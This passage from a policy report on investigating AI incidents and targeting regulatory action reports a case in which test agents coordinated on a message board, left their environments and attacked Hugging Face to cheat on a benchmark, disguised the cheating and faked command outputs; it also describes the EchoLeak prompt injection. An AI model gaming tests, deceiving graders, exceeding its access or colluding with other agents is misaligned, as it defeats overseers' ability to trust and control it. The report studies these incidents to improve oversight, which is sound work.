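Many useless factors also pass the but-for test. For example, the existence of Hugging Face passes as a cause of the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators therefore keep the factors that someone can feasibly change and that are likely to matter again. Impossible tasks are a good candidate. The agent in May had one, and the agent that started the July message board judged that it had one too, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).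 An evaluator can check that a task has an honest solution before giving it to an agent.

The choice of lever can also depend on why the agents acted. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers to the test. According to Greenblatt's summary, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later studied about 1,300 transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents had used the message board and 700 had joined the attack. The reason the agents gave most often was to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

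Hiding the answers would have done little to prevent cheating, because within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any task in the test. They mistakenly expected the scoring program to fail any agent that cheated openly, and they spent much of their effort making the cheating look legitimate. Training models not to cheat would address the problem more directly than hiding the answers.

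This finding relies on what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what causes its behaviour. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had also deliberately made a command appear to return something it hadn't, although the cases the investigators saw were obvious trials. Investigators therefore need at least one set of logs that agents can't alter.

OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards or its own investigation worked. The outside researchers could therefore study why agents joined the attack, but not why nobody stopped them. The account of the June alert comes only from OpenAI.

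### Three methods and the records they need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes three kinds of cause. System factors, such as training data and the software around the model, stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors, such as the task, the tools and the web pages the agent reads, are specific to a particular use. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act. The term "cognitive" describes visible behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think like people.

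The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The system factor was software that didn't filter the instructions, and the contextual factor was the email. The cognitive error is unclear. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a user's request, or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Determining which would require Copilot's internal logs, which are not public.

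A fault tree starts from a failure and works backwards to the combinations of events that could cause it. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend borrowing the method from nuclear power and aviation. Suppose a company loses its data for good only if an agent issues a deletion command (2% a year), the confirmation step fails (10%) and the backups are lost too (5%). If these are independent, the risk is

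0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000 a year. But if the agent's login also opens the backups, the last figure could be close to 100%, and the risk rises 20-fold to one in 500. The tree then points to a lever, which is a separate login for the backups.

When any one of several events is enough to cause an incident, removing one of them does much less to prevent it. If agents have five independent ways out of a test environment and a 10% chance of finding each, the chance of an escape is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Closing one route lowers it only to 34%. This may be why OpenAI's repairs in early July made so little difference.

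CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory, covers everyone who could have kept the system safe. The analyst lists the losses and events, then maps who controls whom and what feedback each party gets. Next, the analyst works out what each party contributed and why, finds the flaws in the overall structure, and recommends changes.

*Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) applies the method to an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical care. Engineers had trained it to predict insurance costs as a stand-in for medical need. Some groups use less care than they need, so their costs understated how ill they were. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. The system automatically enrolled everyone who scored above the 97th percentile. Administrators had approved a model they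 couldn't inspect, and nobody received feedback on how well it worked in practice.

Walsh and Schulker point out that letting doctors decide works only if the doctors don't share the algorithm's bias, and in this case they did. They recommend predicting a better measure of need, such as the number of chronic conditions, and publishing the results of the algorithm's decisions.

A CAST analysis of the Hugging Face attack would focus on how warnings travelled inside OpenAI. One team had noticed the message board in late May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know it existed or why it mattered. Ezell and colleagues' categories describe the agent and its surroundings, so they have no obvious place for this failure. Their framework is better suited to explaining why the agents behaved as they did.

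| Method | What it is best at finding | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | Why an agent acted as it did | Prompts, reasoning, actions, model versions, change logs and details of the tools |
| Fault tree | Which combinations of failures are enough to cause harm | Failure rates, and evidence on whether parts fail together |
| CAST | Why people and safeguards didn't prevent the harm | Responsibilities, approvals, known risks and the routes by which staff pass on warnings |

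Public incident databases contain few of these records. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators need to know how a system's design and safeguards changed after release, and that companies may not record these changes.

Companies also delete logs. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. OpenAI noticed the July attack 72 days after the first warning sign. By then, a company that kept its test logs for only 30 days would have lost the records from May.

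### Warning signs and shared causes

The team's discovery in May, the alert in June and the crash in July could all have helped to predict the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. But the June alert didn't cause the attack, so silencing the alert wouldn't have prevented it. OpenAI could have changed how it responded, for instance by requiring staff to stop the test at any sign of agents reaching the internet and to restart it only with a senior person's approval.

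The indicators discussed earlier would have done worse than these signs. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype with no customers, so its deployment breadth was close to zero. Its training compute probably wouldn't have singled it out either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the activity in METR and Redwood's estimate. That share isn't adjusted for the number of agents running on each model, so it can't show which model was more dangerous per agent.

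According to The Decoder, METR says that Anthropic has reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The way companies build test environments may be a shared cause of these incidents.

OpenAI tested highly capable models with reduced safeguards in an environment that was less isolated than the company thought. Calling the environment "misconfigured" would be too narrow, because the shared login was deliberate and the agents used flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's maker knew about. It is uncertain whether the same conditions explain the incidents elsewhere, because companies disclose few details and don't say how many similar tests stayed contained.

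Ranking developers by risk would not reveal a cause they all share. Suppose five developers each run 200 tests a year, 20 of them in environments with a gap, and agents escape in a fifth of those 20. Every developer then has four escapes a year, so they all rank equally. Ranking tests by whether their environment has a gap would distinguish risky tests from safe ones very well, since the escape rate is 20% in environments with a gap and zero in the rest. Closing the gaps would prevent all 20 escapes across the five developers.

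### Six mechanisms of harm

Other incidents call for entirely different levers. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, is the CSET study that found only a weak link between harm and capability. It divides incidents by the mechanism that led to harm, and each mechanism suggests its own remedies:

| Mechanism | Example | Possible levers |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that create fake nude images of real people | A ban, or strict rules and oversight where society accepts the use, as in defence |
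| Misuse | Forum users who faked celebrities' voices to spread hate | Limits on access and on harmful outputs |
| Attacks on AI systems | Prompts that get around a chatbot's safeguards | Backup checks, so that no vital decision rests on one input |
| AI failure | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of recipients | Testing before and after release, and a way to appeal |
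| Failure of human oversight | British visa cancellations after software flagged 97% of English-test recordings as suspicious and reviewers ruled over half of the flagged tests invalid | Better interfaces, real power to overrule the software, and checks for odd patterns across many decisions |
| Integration harm | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff unpredictable hours | An assessment with affected people before deployment |

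The Starbucks software did what its designers intended, so making it more accurate might not have helped the workers. In the British case, human reviewers checked every flagged test but trusted the software too much. Hoffmann warns that the remedies for this are uncertain too. Showing people how an AI system reached its answer sometimes makes them rely on it more.

In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, 89 involved an AI failure, more than any other mechanism. Better testing would have prevented only the incidents whose failures it caught, or about 22 if it caught a quarter of them. Hoffmann suspects that journalists overlook integration harm, which would make it look rarer than it is.

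For 48 of the incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether someone had built a harmful tool or misused an ordinary one. This distinction affects whether to act against the developer or mainly against the user. An incident can also have several mechanisms. The Hugging Face attack seems to combine an AI failure, in her broad sense of unexpected behaviour, with a failure of human oversight.

### From one incident to an average effect

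Even a flawless investigation covers only one case. Suppose investigators prove that stopping a test after an alert would have prevented an attack. A regulator considering a rule to stop tests after all similar alerts also needs to know how many of those alerts come before attacks, and can't learn that from investigating one attack. If there are 100 similar alerts a year and only one comes before an attack, the rule would prevent one attack and interrupt 99 harmless tests. That may well be justified.

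Comparing many incidents helps only if the investigators also look at cases where nothing went wrong. Imagine that nine of ten escapes involved a shared login. If 90% of uneventful tests had one too, the login tells us nothing. If only 30% did, the odds of finding a shared login are 9 to 1 among escapes and 3 to 7 among other tests, so the ratio is

(9/1) / (3/7) = 21

Because escapes are rare, this means that tests with a shared login are roughly 21 times as likely to end in an escape as tests without one. Ten escapes are too few for a precise figure, and confounding could still explain some of the difference, for example if developers share logins mainly in their most ambitious tests. METR wants companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases, preferably with independent researchers. Those investigations would be far more informative if companies also logged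 ordinary tests.

### Before and after: the deepfake policies

Another approach is to compare the number of incidents before and after a change. Abraham and colleagues did this for 22 laws, company policies and other events that might have affected deepfakes. They compared the three months before each event with the three months after, using the adjusted measure of deepfake risk described earlier. Some of the results were:

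| Event | Change in standard deviations | p-value, corrected for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's contest to improve deepfake detection, December 2019 | +1.77 | 0.006 |
| TikTok's policy update, August 2020 | −1.78 | 0.002 |
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, November 2023 | +0.44 | 0.288 |
| EU AI Act enters into force, August 2024 | +0.29 | 0.068 |

Abraham and colleagues also grouped events into four waves and compared six-month periods. Risk rose significantly around the early bans of January 2020 and the technical standards of January 2022, but didn't change clearly around the international agreements of 2023 or the labelling rules of 2024. They conclude that a policy can reduce risk when it reaches a platform that controls what people post, but that broad frameworks can't reach anonymous users of free software.

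The data contain far too few incidents to support this theory, although it is sensible. The AI Incident Database recorded about 0.2 deepfake incidents a month until June 2020 and 0.3 a month from July 2020 to February 2022. At those rates, the six months around TikTok's policy would contain one or two incidents on average. At 0.3 a month, the chance of a three-month period with no incidents is e^−0.9, or 41%, even if the policy had no effect.

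A fall of 1.78 standard deviations is possible with so few incidents because the measure compares the actual number with the number predicted by a statistical model. In a month with no incidents, the measure depends entirely on the predicted number, which rises with the popularity of deepfake tools. From the period before July 2020 to the period after it, adjusted risk fell by 0.78 standard deviations while the number of incidents per month rose slightly.

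The timing is also wrong. Abraham and colleagues used an algorithm to find the lasting changes in the series, and it put the start of the low period in July 2020, a month before TikTok's policy. In their more detailed version, they label the period "COVID-era suppression", which is a competing explanation.

Crediting TikTok with the fall would also mean blaming Facebook's contest for an almost equal rise eight months earlier. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the contest may have helped people discover ways to misuse the technology. But it seems more likely that the measure swings widely when incidents are rare. Several of the events were also so close together that monthly data can't separate their effects. For example, California's law and Facebook's ban on deepfakes both date from the first week of January 2020.

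The null results are just as weak. The table dates the EU AI Act to August 2024, but the Act's first bans took effect in February 2025, so there was little reason to expect a fall in the three months after August 2024. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is descriptive and that nobody assigned the policies at random.

A better study would count deepfakes on TikTok and on a similar platform that kept its old rules. If they fell from 100 to 60 a month on TikTok and from 100 to 90 on the other platform, the estimated effect of the policy would be a fall of about 30 a month rather than 40, assuming the two platforms would otherwise have changed in the same way.

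### Switching a safeguard on and off

Developers can avoid many of these problems by running the same tests with and without a safeguard. Suppose a developer gives an agent 400 risky tasks in a closed environment and randomly picks 200 of them for a confirmation step. The agent causes 24 accidents (12%) without the step and eight (4%) with it, a difference of 8 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 3 to 13. Chance is an unlikely explanation, and random assignment rules out confounding.

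However, the result applies only to the test environment, and real customers may give the agent tasks that nobody tested. Safeguards and other changes can also interact. Ezell and colleagues recount that when an update made OpenAI's model GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company suspected a combination of changes that had each looked helpful alone. A developer should therefore test changes together as well as separately.

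OpenAI claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Even if that is right, detection prevents harm only if it leads to action. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the test continued. A useful experiment would include the staff who receive the alert and measure how often they stop the agent in time.

A randomised rollout can measure a safeguard's effect in actual use. The developer gives the safeguard to a random half of its customers, compares their incidents with the other half's, and then gives it to everyone if it works. Because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, the difference in their incidents estimates the safeguard's average effect.

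This is difficult when incidents are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the incident rate from 10% a year to 4%, the developer would need about 280 deployments in each group. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% would take about 4,700 in each. The regulator with 1,000 deployments could run the first trial but not the second. Counting near misses too would help, as long as the safeguard affects them in the same way as real accidents. If the safeguard is a change to a model that many customers share, the developer can't give it to half of them without running two versions.

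### Catastrophes that have not happened

None of these methods works for a disaster with no past cases, so analysts build a causal risk model, which divides a possible catastrophe into steps and gives each a probability. They can use fault trees to find the ways a system might fail. Event trees run in the other direction, from an initial event, such as the theft of a model, to its possible consequences.

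Consider a model of an attack on a power grid. Suppose 20 criminal groups try each year, and each has a 30% chance of finding a weakness with an AI model's help. A group that finds one has a 20% chance of getting in, and then a 5% chance of causing a major blackout. Each attempt succeeds with probability

0.30 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.003

so the chance of at least one major blackout is 1 − 0.997^20, or about 5.8% a year. If the groups had only a 10% chance of finding a weakness without AI, the risk would be 2.0%. The AI model would then add nearly four percentage points.

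Evaluators can help estimate the first probability by measuring how often an AI model finds weaknesses in practice systems. Estimates for the later steps depend largely on expert judgement. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The experts could say, for example, which hacking task an AI model would have to complete before criminals became 10 percentage points more likely to get malware into a large American company.

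If each of the three probabilities could be three times too high or too low, the yearly risk could be anywhere from 0.2% to 82%. The errors will often partly cancel out, but not if the experts share a mistaken assumption. Agreement among the experts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. They also can't learn from outcomes if there haven't been any.

A causal risk model is more reliable for comparing levers than for estimating the total risk. As long as the risk is small, halving the chance of any one step roughly halves the total, even if the other numbers are wrong. This assumes that attackers don't switch to another route. A grid operator could use the model to decide whether a given sum would do more good spent on making break-ins harder or on making blackouts shorter.

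The total also leaves out any route that nobody thought of. Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended testing, in which experts look for dangers outside the existing categories, and revising the risk model whenever they find one. OpenAI describes its agents' first messages to one another as an unexpected use of the software service. An event tree from April 2026 would probably not have included a step in which hundreds of agents in separate test environments worked together.

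## Ranking systems by risk and ranking them by expected benefit

A regulator who knows each deployment's training compute, permissions, number of users and incident record still has to decide where to start. One deployment may have a clean record but dangerous permissions, while another has a bad record but safer permissions. To rank them, the regulator needs a rule that combines the indicators into one number. The regulator also has to decide whether that number should measure risk or the expected benefit of acting, because the deployments most likely to cause harm aren't always the ones where action would prevent the most harm.

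### Combining several indicators

The simplest method is to let experts choose how much each indicator counts. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score of this kind for 29 types of AI weakness, such as leaks of personal data and poisoned training data. Each type gets a likelihood (L) from 0 to 5, depending on how often it appears in the AI Incident Database, and an impact (I) from 1 to 5. A formula converts the two into a severity between 0 and 1:

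U = 1 − e^(−3 × L × I / 25)

The final score is a weighted average of this severity (35%) and five ratings, also between 0 and 1. The ratings cover the sensitivity of the setting (15%), the level of oversight (15%), the technical exposure (10%), the public reach (10%) and the risk that remains after safeguards (15%).

For discriminatory outcomes in a public chatbot, L and I are both 5, so the severity is 0.95. The five ratings for a chatbot add 0.4375, so the score is 0.35 × 0.95 + 0.4375 = 0.77, which counts as "high".

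The weights have some odd consequences. All 29 weaknesses of the chatbot share the same five ratings, so their scores can only range from 0.44 to 0.77, below the 0.85 threshold for "critical", however common and harmful a weakness is. Discriminatory outcomes score 0.86 with the default ratings for a hiring tool, so they count as critical. The oversight rating also rises when an operator replaces documented internal procedures with externally audited ones, so better governance can raise the risk score.

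The likelihoods are also shaky, since they depend on raw incident counts with no adjustment for exposure. Muhammad and colleagues describe sorting each of more than 1,200 incidents into one of the 29 types, but the counts they list add up to only 624.

The CORTEX paper tested ten of its scores by changing the inputs slightly at random, 1,000 times each. The score for discriminatory outcomes had a median of 0.769 and exceeded 0.783 in only a tenth of the runs, so small changes to the inputs have little effect on it. The test doesn't show whether weaknesses with high scores go on to cause more incidents, and there seems to be no published test that does. CORTEX scores weaknesses within a system, so a regulator would need a further rule to rank whole systems.

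A statistical model instead estimates the weights from past incidents. Suppose a model fitted to incident records gives a typical coding agent odds of 1 to 999 of an incident this year. It multiplies the odds by ten if the agent can write to a production database, and by three if nobody has to confirm its commands. An agent with both features has odds of 30 to 999, or a risk of about 2.9%. The weights no longer depend on opinion, but estimating them requires many incidents. An old rule of thumb is to have at least ten incidents per weight, so 50 incidents would support a model with about five features, which experts would still have to choose.

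Insurers use rating schedules, which award points for specific features. Trout and colleagues describe two American examples. One scores communities from 0 to 105.5 on their emergency communications, fire department and water supply. The other uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Property insurers charge less where the scores are better. Many of the scored items are causal levers as well as indicators, because a community can buy fire engines or enforce its codes.

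Trout and colleagues suggest a similar score for AI agents, based on their guardrails, monitoring, results under stress tests and the operator's governance. They also give a formula for the premium:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) / (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the system's design, the sector, and the chance that many customers suffer losses at once. Suppose the average loss is $50,000, one session in 100,000 causes a loss, and a company runs 200,000 sessions a year. The expected annual loss is then $100,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for working in health care and 1.2 for relying on a popular model, the result is $144,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $160,000.

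There is little data on AI losses, so Trout and colleagues would estimate the probability of a loss from tests in which an agent does its normal work, and the size of the worst losses from deliberate attempts to break it. Unlike records of past losses, these tests measure the current system. But a test result is only an indicator until someone compares it with actual losses.

Nobody can yet make that comparison for the proposed AI score, because insurers haven't built it. Trout and colleagues support the existing schedules by citing a finding that updated building codes bring $11 in benefits per dollar of cost. This is evidence that the codes work, but it doesn't establish that the schedules rank communities correctly. The lead author's company also maintains a standard for AI agents that requires quarterly tests, so it has a commercial interest in insurers using test results.

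### Testing a ranking against later incidents

To test a ranking, a regulator should score every deployment at the start of a year and count the incidents that follow. The test should exclude old incidents that helped to set the scores. CORTEX, for example, would probably look accurate if someone checked it against the database entries that determined its likelihoods.

Suppose there are 10,000 deployments, of which 50 will have a serious incident this year. A score flags 500 of them:

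| | Serious incident | No serious incident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,480 | 9,500 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The precision is 30/500, or 6%. The average rate is 0.5%, so a flagged deployment is 12 times as likely as the average one to have a serious incident. But 94% of the flags are false alarms, and the score misses 20 of the 50 incidents.

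With 500 flags and only 50 incidents, the highest possible precision is 10%, so 6% is better than it sounds. Overall accuracy, the share of deployments that the score classifies correctly, is much less informative. It is 95.1% here, but it would be 99.5% for a score that never flagged anything.

The regulator can raise the precision by flagging fewer deployments, at the cost of missing more incidents. The same score might give these results:

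| Deployments flagged | Incidents caught | Precision | Share of all incidents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 12% | 24% |
| 500 | 30 | 6% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 44 | 2.2% | 88% |

Which list is best depends on how many deployments the regulator can examine and how bad it is to miss one.

Alarms in actual use can perform much worse than this. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An outside evaluation found that it raised alerts on 18% of hospital patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It caught 33% of cases, less than twice the 18% or so that alerts on the same number of randomly chosen patients would have caught. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore the correct ones.

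Even with a year's data on 10,000 deployments and 30 of 50 incidents caught, the 95% interval for the share caught runs from about 46% to 74%. The regulator may also hear about a larger share of incidents among the deployments it examines than among the rest. If half of the incidents among unflagged deployments went unreported, the score would have missed 40 rather than 20, and the true share caught would be 30/70, or 43%.

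Precision depends only on which deployments the score flags. It doesn't matter whether the score gives them a risk of 6% or 60%. Calibration, or how well predicted risks match actual rates, depends on the numbers themselves. Suppose the score sorted the same 10,000 deployments into three groups:

| Predicted risk | Deployments | Incidents predicted | Incidents that happened | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
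| 20% | 100 | 20 | 12 | 12% |
| 5% | 400 | 20 | 18 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9.5 | 20 | 0.21% |

The predictions total 49.5 incidents, close to the actual 50, and rank the groups correctly, but they are too extreme. They overstate the risk at the top by two-thirds and give less than half the true risk at the bottom. An insurer who used them to price policies would overcharge the riskiest customers and lose money on most of the others. A regulator who only wanted to know where to look first could still use the ranking.

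Conversely, a perfectly calibrated score can be useless for ranking. If it gave all 10,000 deployments a risk of 0.5%, it would be calibrated, but the regulator would have to pick 500 at random. A CORTEX score of 0.77 can't be checked for calibration, because it isn't meant as a probability.

### Rankings for catastrophes

These tests cannot evaluate a ranking for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. If no deployment has ever caused one, every score has a precision of zero, and the share of catastrophes caught is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero.

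The first catastrophe wouldn't show whether the ranking works either. If the system responsible had been in the top 5%, that would be weak evidence for the ranking, because a random ranking would put it there one time in 20. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only after two or three catastrophes caused by systems in the top 5%.

A regulator could instead test the ranking on near misses, which are probably far more common and so would give more precise estimates. With 1,000 near misses in place of 50 serious incidents, the margin of error on the share caught would shrink by a factor of about 4.5. But a ranking that predicts near misses will predict catastrophes only if the two have similar causes. If a coding agent nearly deletes a database, that is some evidence about the risk of actual deletions but poor evidence about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

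Safeguards can also turn incidents into near misses. Suppose 100 coding agents have separate backups and 100 don't, and each group wrongly deletes 20 databases a year. With backups, operators restore 18 databases before anyone is harmed, which leaves 18 near misses and two incidents. Without backups, all 20 deletions become incidents, and there are no near misses. If the regulator judged a score by how well it predicted near misses, the best score would rank the safer group as more dangerous.

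The regulator would do better to count all 40 deletions, whether or not they caused harm. The score would then predict how often agents make the mistake, and the regulator could separately estimate how often the mistake leads to harm. For catastrophes, the regulator might similarly count every time an agent escaped its test environment. It would still need a causal risk model to estimate the chance that an escape would lead to disaster, so part of the ranking would remain untested.

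### Highest risk or largest effect

Even a ranking that passed every test could direct the regulator to the wrong deployments. Suppose the regulator can require a person to confirm every deletion, but it has enough staff to enforce this for only one group of 100 deployments:

| | Risk without the order | Risk with the order | Incidents averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 18% | 2 |
| Group B | 10% | 3% | 7 |

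A regulator that targets by baseline risk will act on group A, because its deployments are twice as likely to have an incident as group B's. If it targets by treatment effect, it will act on group B, where the intervention prevents more incidents. The two groups will have 30 incidents between them if the regulator does nothing, 28 if it acts on A, and 23 if it acts on B.

Group A's agents may mostly leak customer data, which the confirmation step doesn't prevent, while group B's mostly delete things. A different intervention could then reverse the result. If limiting access to customer data would cut group A's risk from 20% to 8%, it would avert 12 incidents. A deployment has one baseline risk, but its treatment effect depends on the action, so ranking deployments by effect requires choosing an action.

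The number of incidents averted in each group is the baseline number multiplied by the share that the action prevents:

- Group A: 20 × 10% = 2
- Group B: 10 × 70% = 7

The two rankings would always agree if the action prevented the same share of incidents in every group. They also mostly agree when baseline risk varies much more than the share prevented. They disagree in the example because group A has only twice the risk of group B, while the share of incidents the order prevents is seven times as large in group B.

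### Evidence from workplace inspections

The most relevant evidence comes from workplace inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). OSHA used to list workplaces with high injury rates, and when a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to visit. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used this random selection to measure the effect of inspections. On average, each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%.

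The study used lists from 2001 to 2010, with 6,977 workplaces that the software selected and 9,164 that it didn't. A workplace was counted once for each year it appeared. Johnson and colleagues trained one machine-learning model to predict how many serious injuries a workplace would have without an inspection, and another to predict how many an inspection would prevent.

They could check the injury predictions directly, because uninspected workplaces went on to report their injuries. Among workplaces that the model hadn't seen, the predictions explained 68% of the variation in injuries and were well calibrated, with each extra predicted injury corresponding to 1.03 actual ones. They could check the predicted effects of inspection only by comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces within a group, not for any single workplace.

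One study found that OSHA could have averted up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections had the largest predicted effects, and nearly as many by inspecting those with the most predicted injuries. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade studied.

In a further check on the lists from 2007 to 2010, targeting by predicted injuries averted an estimated 0.79 or 0.97 serious injuries per workplace each year, depending on the data used to train the models, compared with 0.59 or 0.66 for targeting by predicted effect. The margins of error are too wide to establish that targeting by predicted injuries was better.

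Ranking by risk probably did well because an OSHA inspector looks for any kind of hazard and can fine the employer for violations. If an inspection prevents roughly 9% of injuries at any workplace, it prevents about nine where there would have been 100, but only about one where there would have been ten. Injury counts also varied widely between workplaces, and the model could predict much of that variation.

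Some of the improvement over OSHA's lists probably came from better predictions. OSHA selected workplaces by their injury rate two years earlier. The model also used other years and total hours worked, so it could identify large workplaces with many injuries despite a moderate rate.

The result applies only to workplaces that were already dangerous, so it can't establish how well inspections would work at ordinary ones. Workplaces on the lists averaged 12.8 or 7.0 injuries per 100 full-time workers, depending on the list, compared with 2.3 for all private workplaces.

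### Evidence from five other trials

*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2025) evaluates the two ways of ranking using data from five randomised trials. For each trial, Sharma and Wilder used participants' characteristics to predict who would do worst without the treatment and who would gain most from it. They then estimated the average benefit if only the top-ranked people under each ranking had been treated.

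| Treatment | Result of targeting by effect rather than risk |
|---|---|
| Grants to very poor families in India | No clear difference |
| Job training in the United States | Better on average, but within the margin of error |
| Liquorice solution for a sore throat after surgery | No clear difference |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | No clear difference |
| Smaller school classes in Tennessee | Clearly better |

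Targeting by risk tended to beat choosing people at random, but the margins of error overlapped in all five trials. People at higher risk seemed to benefit more in most of the trials, though not from job training. The benefit also varied widely among people with the same risk.

Sharma and Wilder also simulated much better predictions of who would benefit by letting the ranking use people's actual outcomes. Targeting by effect then clearly did better in all five trials. The simulation shows how much accurate predictions of effects could help, but a real decision-maker could not make them this way, because the outcomes come after the decision.

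They then biased the data by deleting the treated people who had gained most and the untreated people who had done worst, to imitate the bias that might arise in records from a programme that didn't choose participants at random. In the simulation, targeting by these biased effects still did at least as well as targeting by risk, even when the bias was fairly severe. They conclude that the main obstacle is a lack of data rich enough to predict effects, and that a large but imperfect set of records may be worth using.

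That conclusion depends on the simulation. With the characteristics the trials recorded, ranking by effect had a clear advantage only for class sizes, and that advantage had disappeared by the time the bias was severe.

### When nobody acts on the ranking

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which students are likely to drop out of school. The observational study mentioned at the start suggested that the system had weak or null effects, but it had no lottery like OSHA's to rule out other differences between students.

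The study also didn't compare targeting by risk with targeting by effect, so it isn't evidence that the system warned schools about the wrong students. Schools may have done little with the warnings, or the help they offered may not have worked, and ranking students by effect wouldn't have solved either problem.

Rankings by effect can fail in the same way. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool to help jobseekers. The tool recommended the programme with the largest estimated effect for each client, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

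### Which case AI resembles

Whether ranking by risk would work well for AI depends partly on the intervention. A general audit resembles an OSHA inspection, because the auditor can look for any problem and ask the operator to fix it. If audits prevent a similar share of incidents in every deployment, the regulator should start with the riskiest ones.

A specific order is less likely to work equally well everywhere. Requiring confirmation before deletions could prevent most accidents like the one at PocketOS, but none of the harm from a biased hiring tool. The share of harm prevented could then range from zero to nearly 100% across systems, and the regulator should give more weight to the expected effect. Even a rough judgement would help, because the regulator can tell without a trial that a hiring tool that can't delete anything won't benefit from the order.

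To find out which ranking works better, a regulator would need to know how baseline risk varies between deployments, and whether the share of incidents that audits prevent varies with that risk. If it had the staff to audit half of the flagged deployments, it could choose them at random, as OSHA did in its lottery, and count incidents in both halves under the same reporting rules. It could then check whether audits prevented more incidents among the riskiest deployments than among the others.

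Serious AI incidents are too rare for this to work quickly. If 2.4 injuries are 9% of the total, a workplace on OSHA's lists could expect about 27 serious injuries in five years, while the 500 flagged deployments in the earlier example have on average 0.06 serious incidents each in a year. If audits halve this rate, the regulator would need about 750 deployments with an audit and 750 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. It would need roughly four times as many to detect a difference between the effects on high-risk and low-risk deployments, if that difference were as large as the average effect.

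### Reasons to rank by risk anyway

Effects are much harder to estimate than risks, which is one reason to rank by risk. Suppose the regulator tries the confirmation order on 100 deployments like those in group A and 100 like those in group B, and leaves another 100 of each alone. It has about a 98% chance of correctly estimating that group A has the higher baseline risk, but also a 22% chance of wrongly estimating that the order works better in group A.

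The noisy ranking is still the better choice in this example. A regulator that follows it will pick group B 78% of the time and avert 0.78 × 7 + 0.22 × 2 = 5.9 incidents on average. If the regulator ranked by risk, it would almost always pick group A and avert two. If the order would instead avert four incidents in group A and five in group B, a regulator with the same amount of data would identify the better group only slightly more than half the time, and choosing correctly would avert only one more incident.

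Often no one has run a trial of the action a regulator is considering. The regulator can still estimate each system's baseline risk from existing records, but it can't learn the action's effect until someone has tried it. For a new kind of order, it therefore has to choose between a risk ranking that it can test and a ranking by expected effect that relies on judgement.

Another argument for ranking by risk is that the people in most danger may have a stronger claim to protection, even if the regulator could prevent more harm elsewhere. In the example, acting on group A would be right if each incident there counted at least 3.5 times as much as one in group B, because 2 × 3.5 = 7.

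Sharma and Wilder calculated how strong such a preference would have to be in their trials for targeting by risk to become better than targeting by effect. When targeting by effect worked at all, someone at the 75th percentile of risk usually had to count about 4.5 times as much as someone at the 25th. They call such weights relatively extreme.

But weaker preferences were sometimes enough. In the class-size trial, a ratio of about 2.7 was sufficient when the analysis used the characteristics actually recorded and a fifth of the data was removed to create bias. The calculation assumes that only people's outcomes matter. The paper accepts that targeting by vulnerability may be more appropriate for someone who thinks people in danger are owed help even when it is less effective.

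For AI, any such claim to an inspection belongs to the people a system could harm, not to its operator, even if the system is dangerous. If group A's deployments decide who receives disability benefits and group B's manage company databases, the regulator has a reason to give group A extra weight. A ranking of systems by risk doesn't capture this reason unless it also accounts for who would be harmed and how badly.

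## When a high score calls for review and when for remedial action

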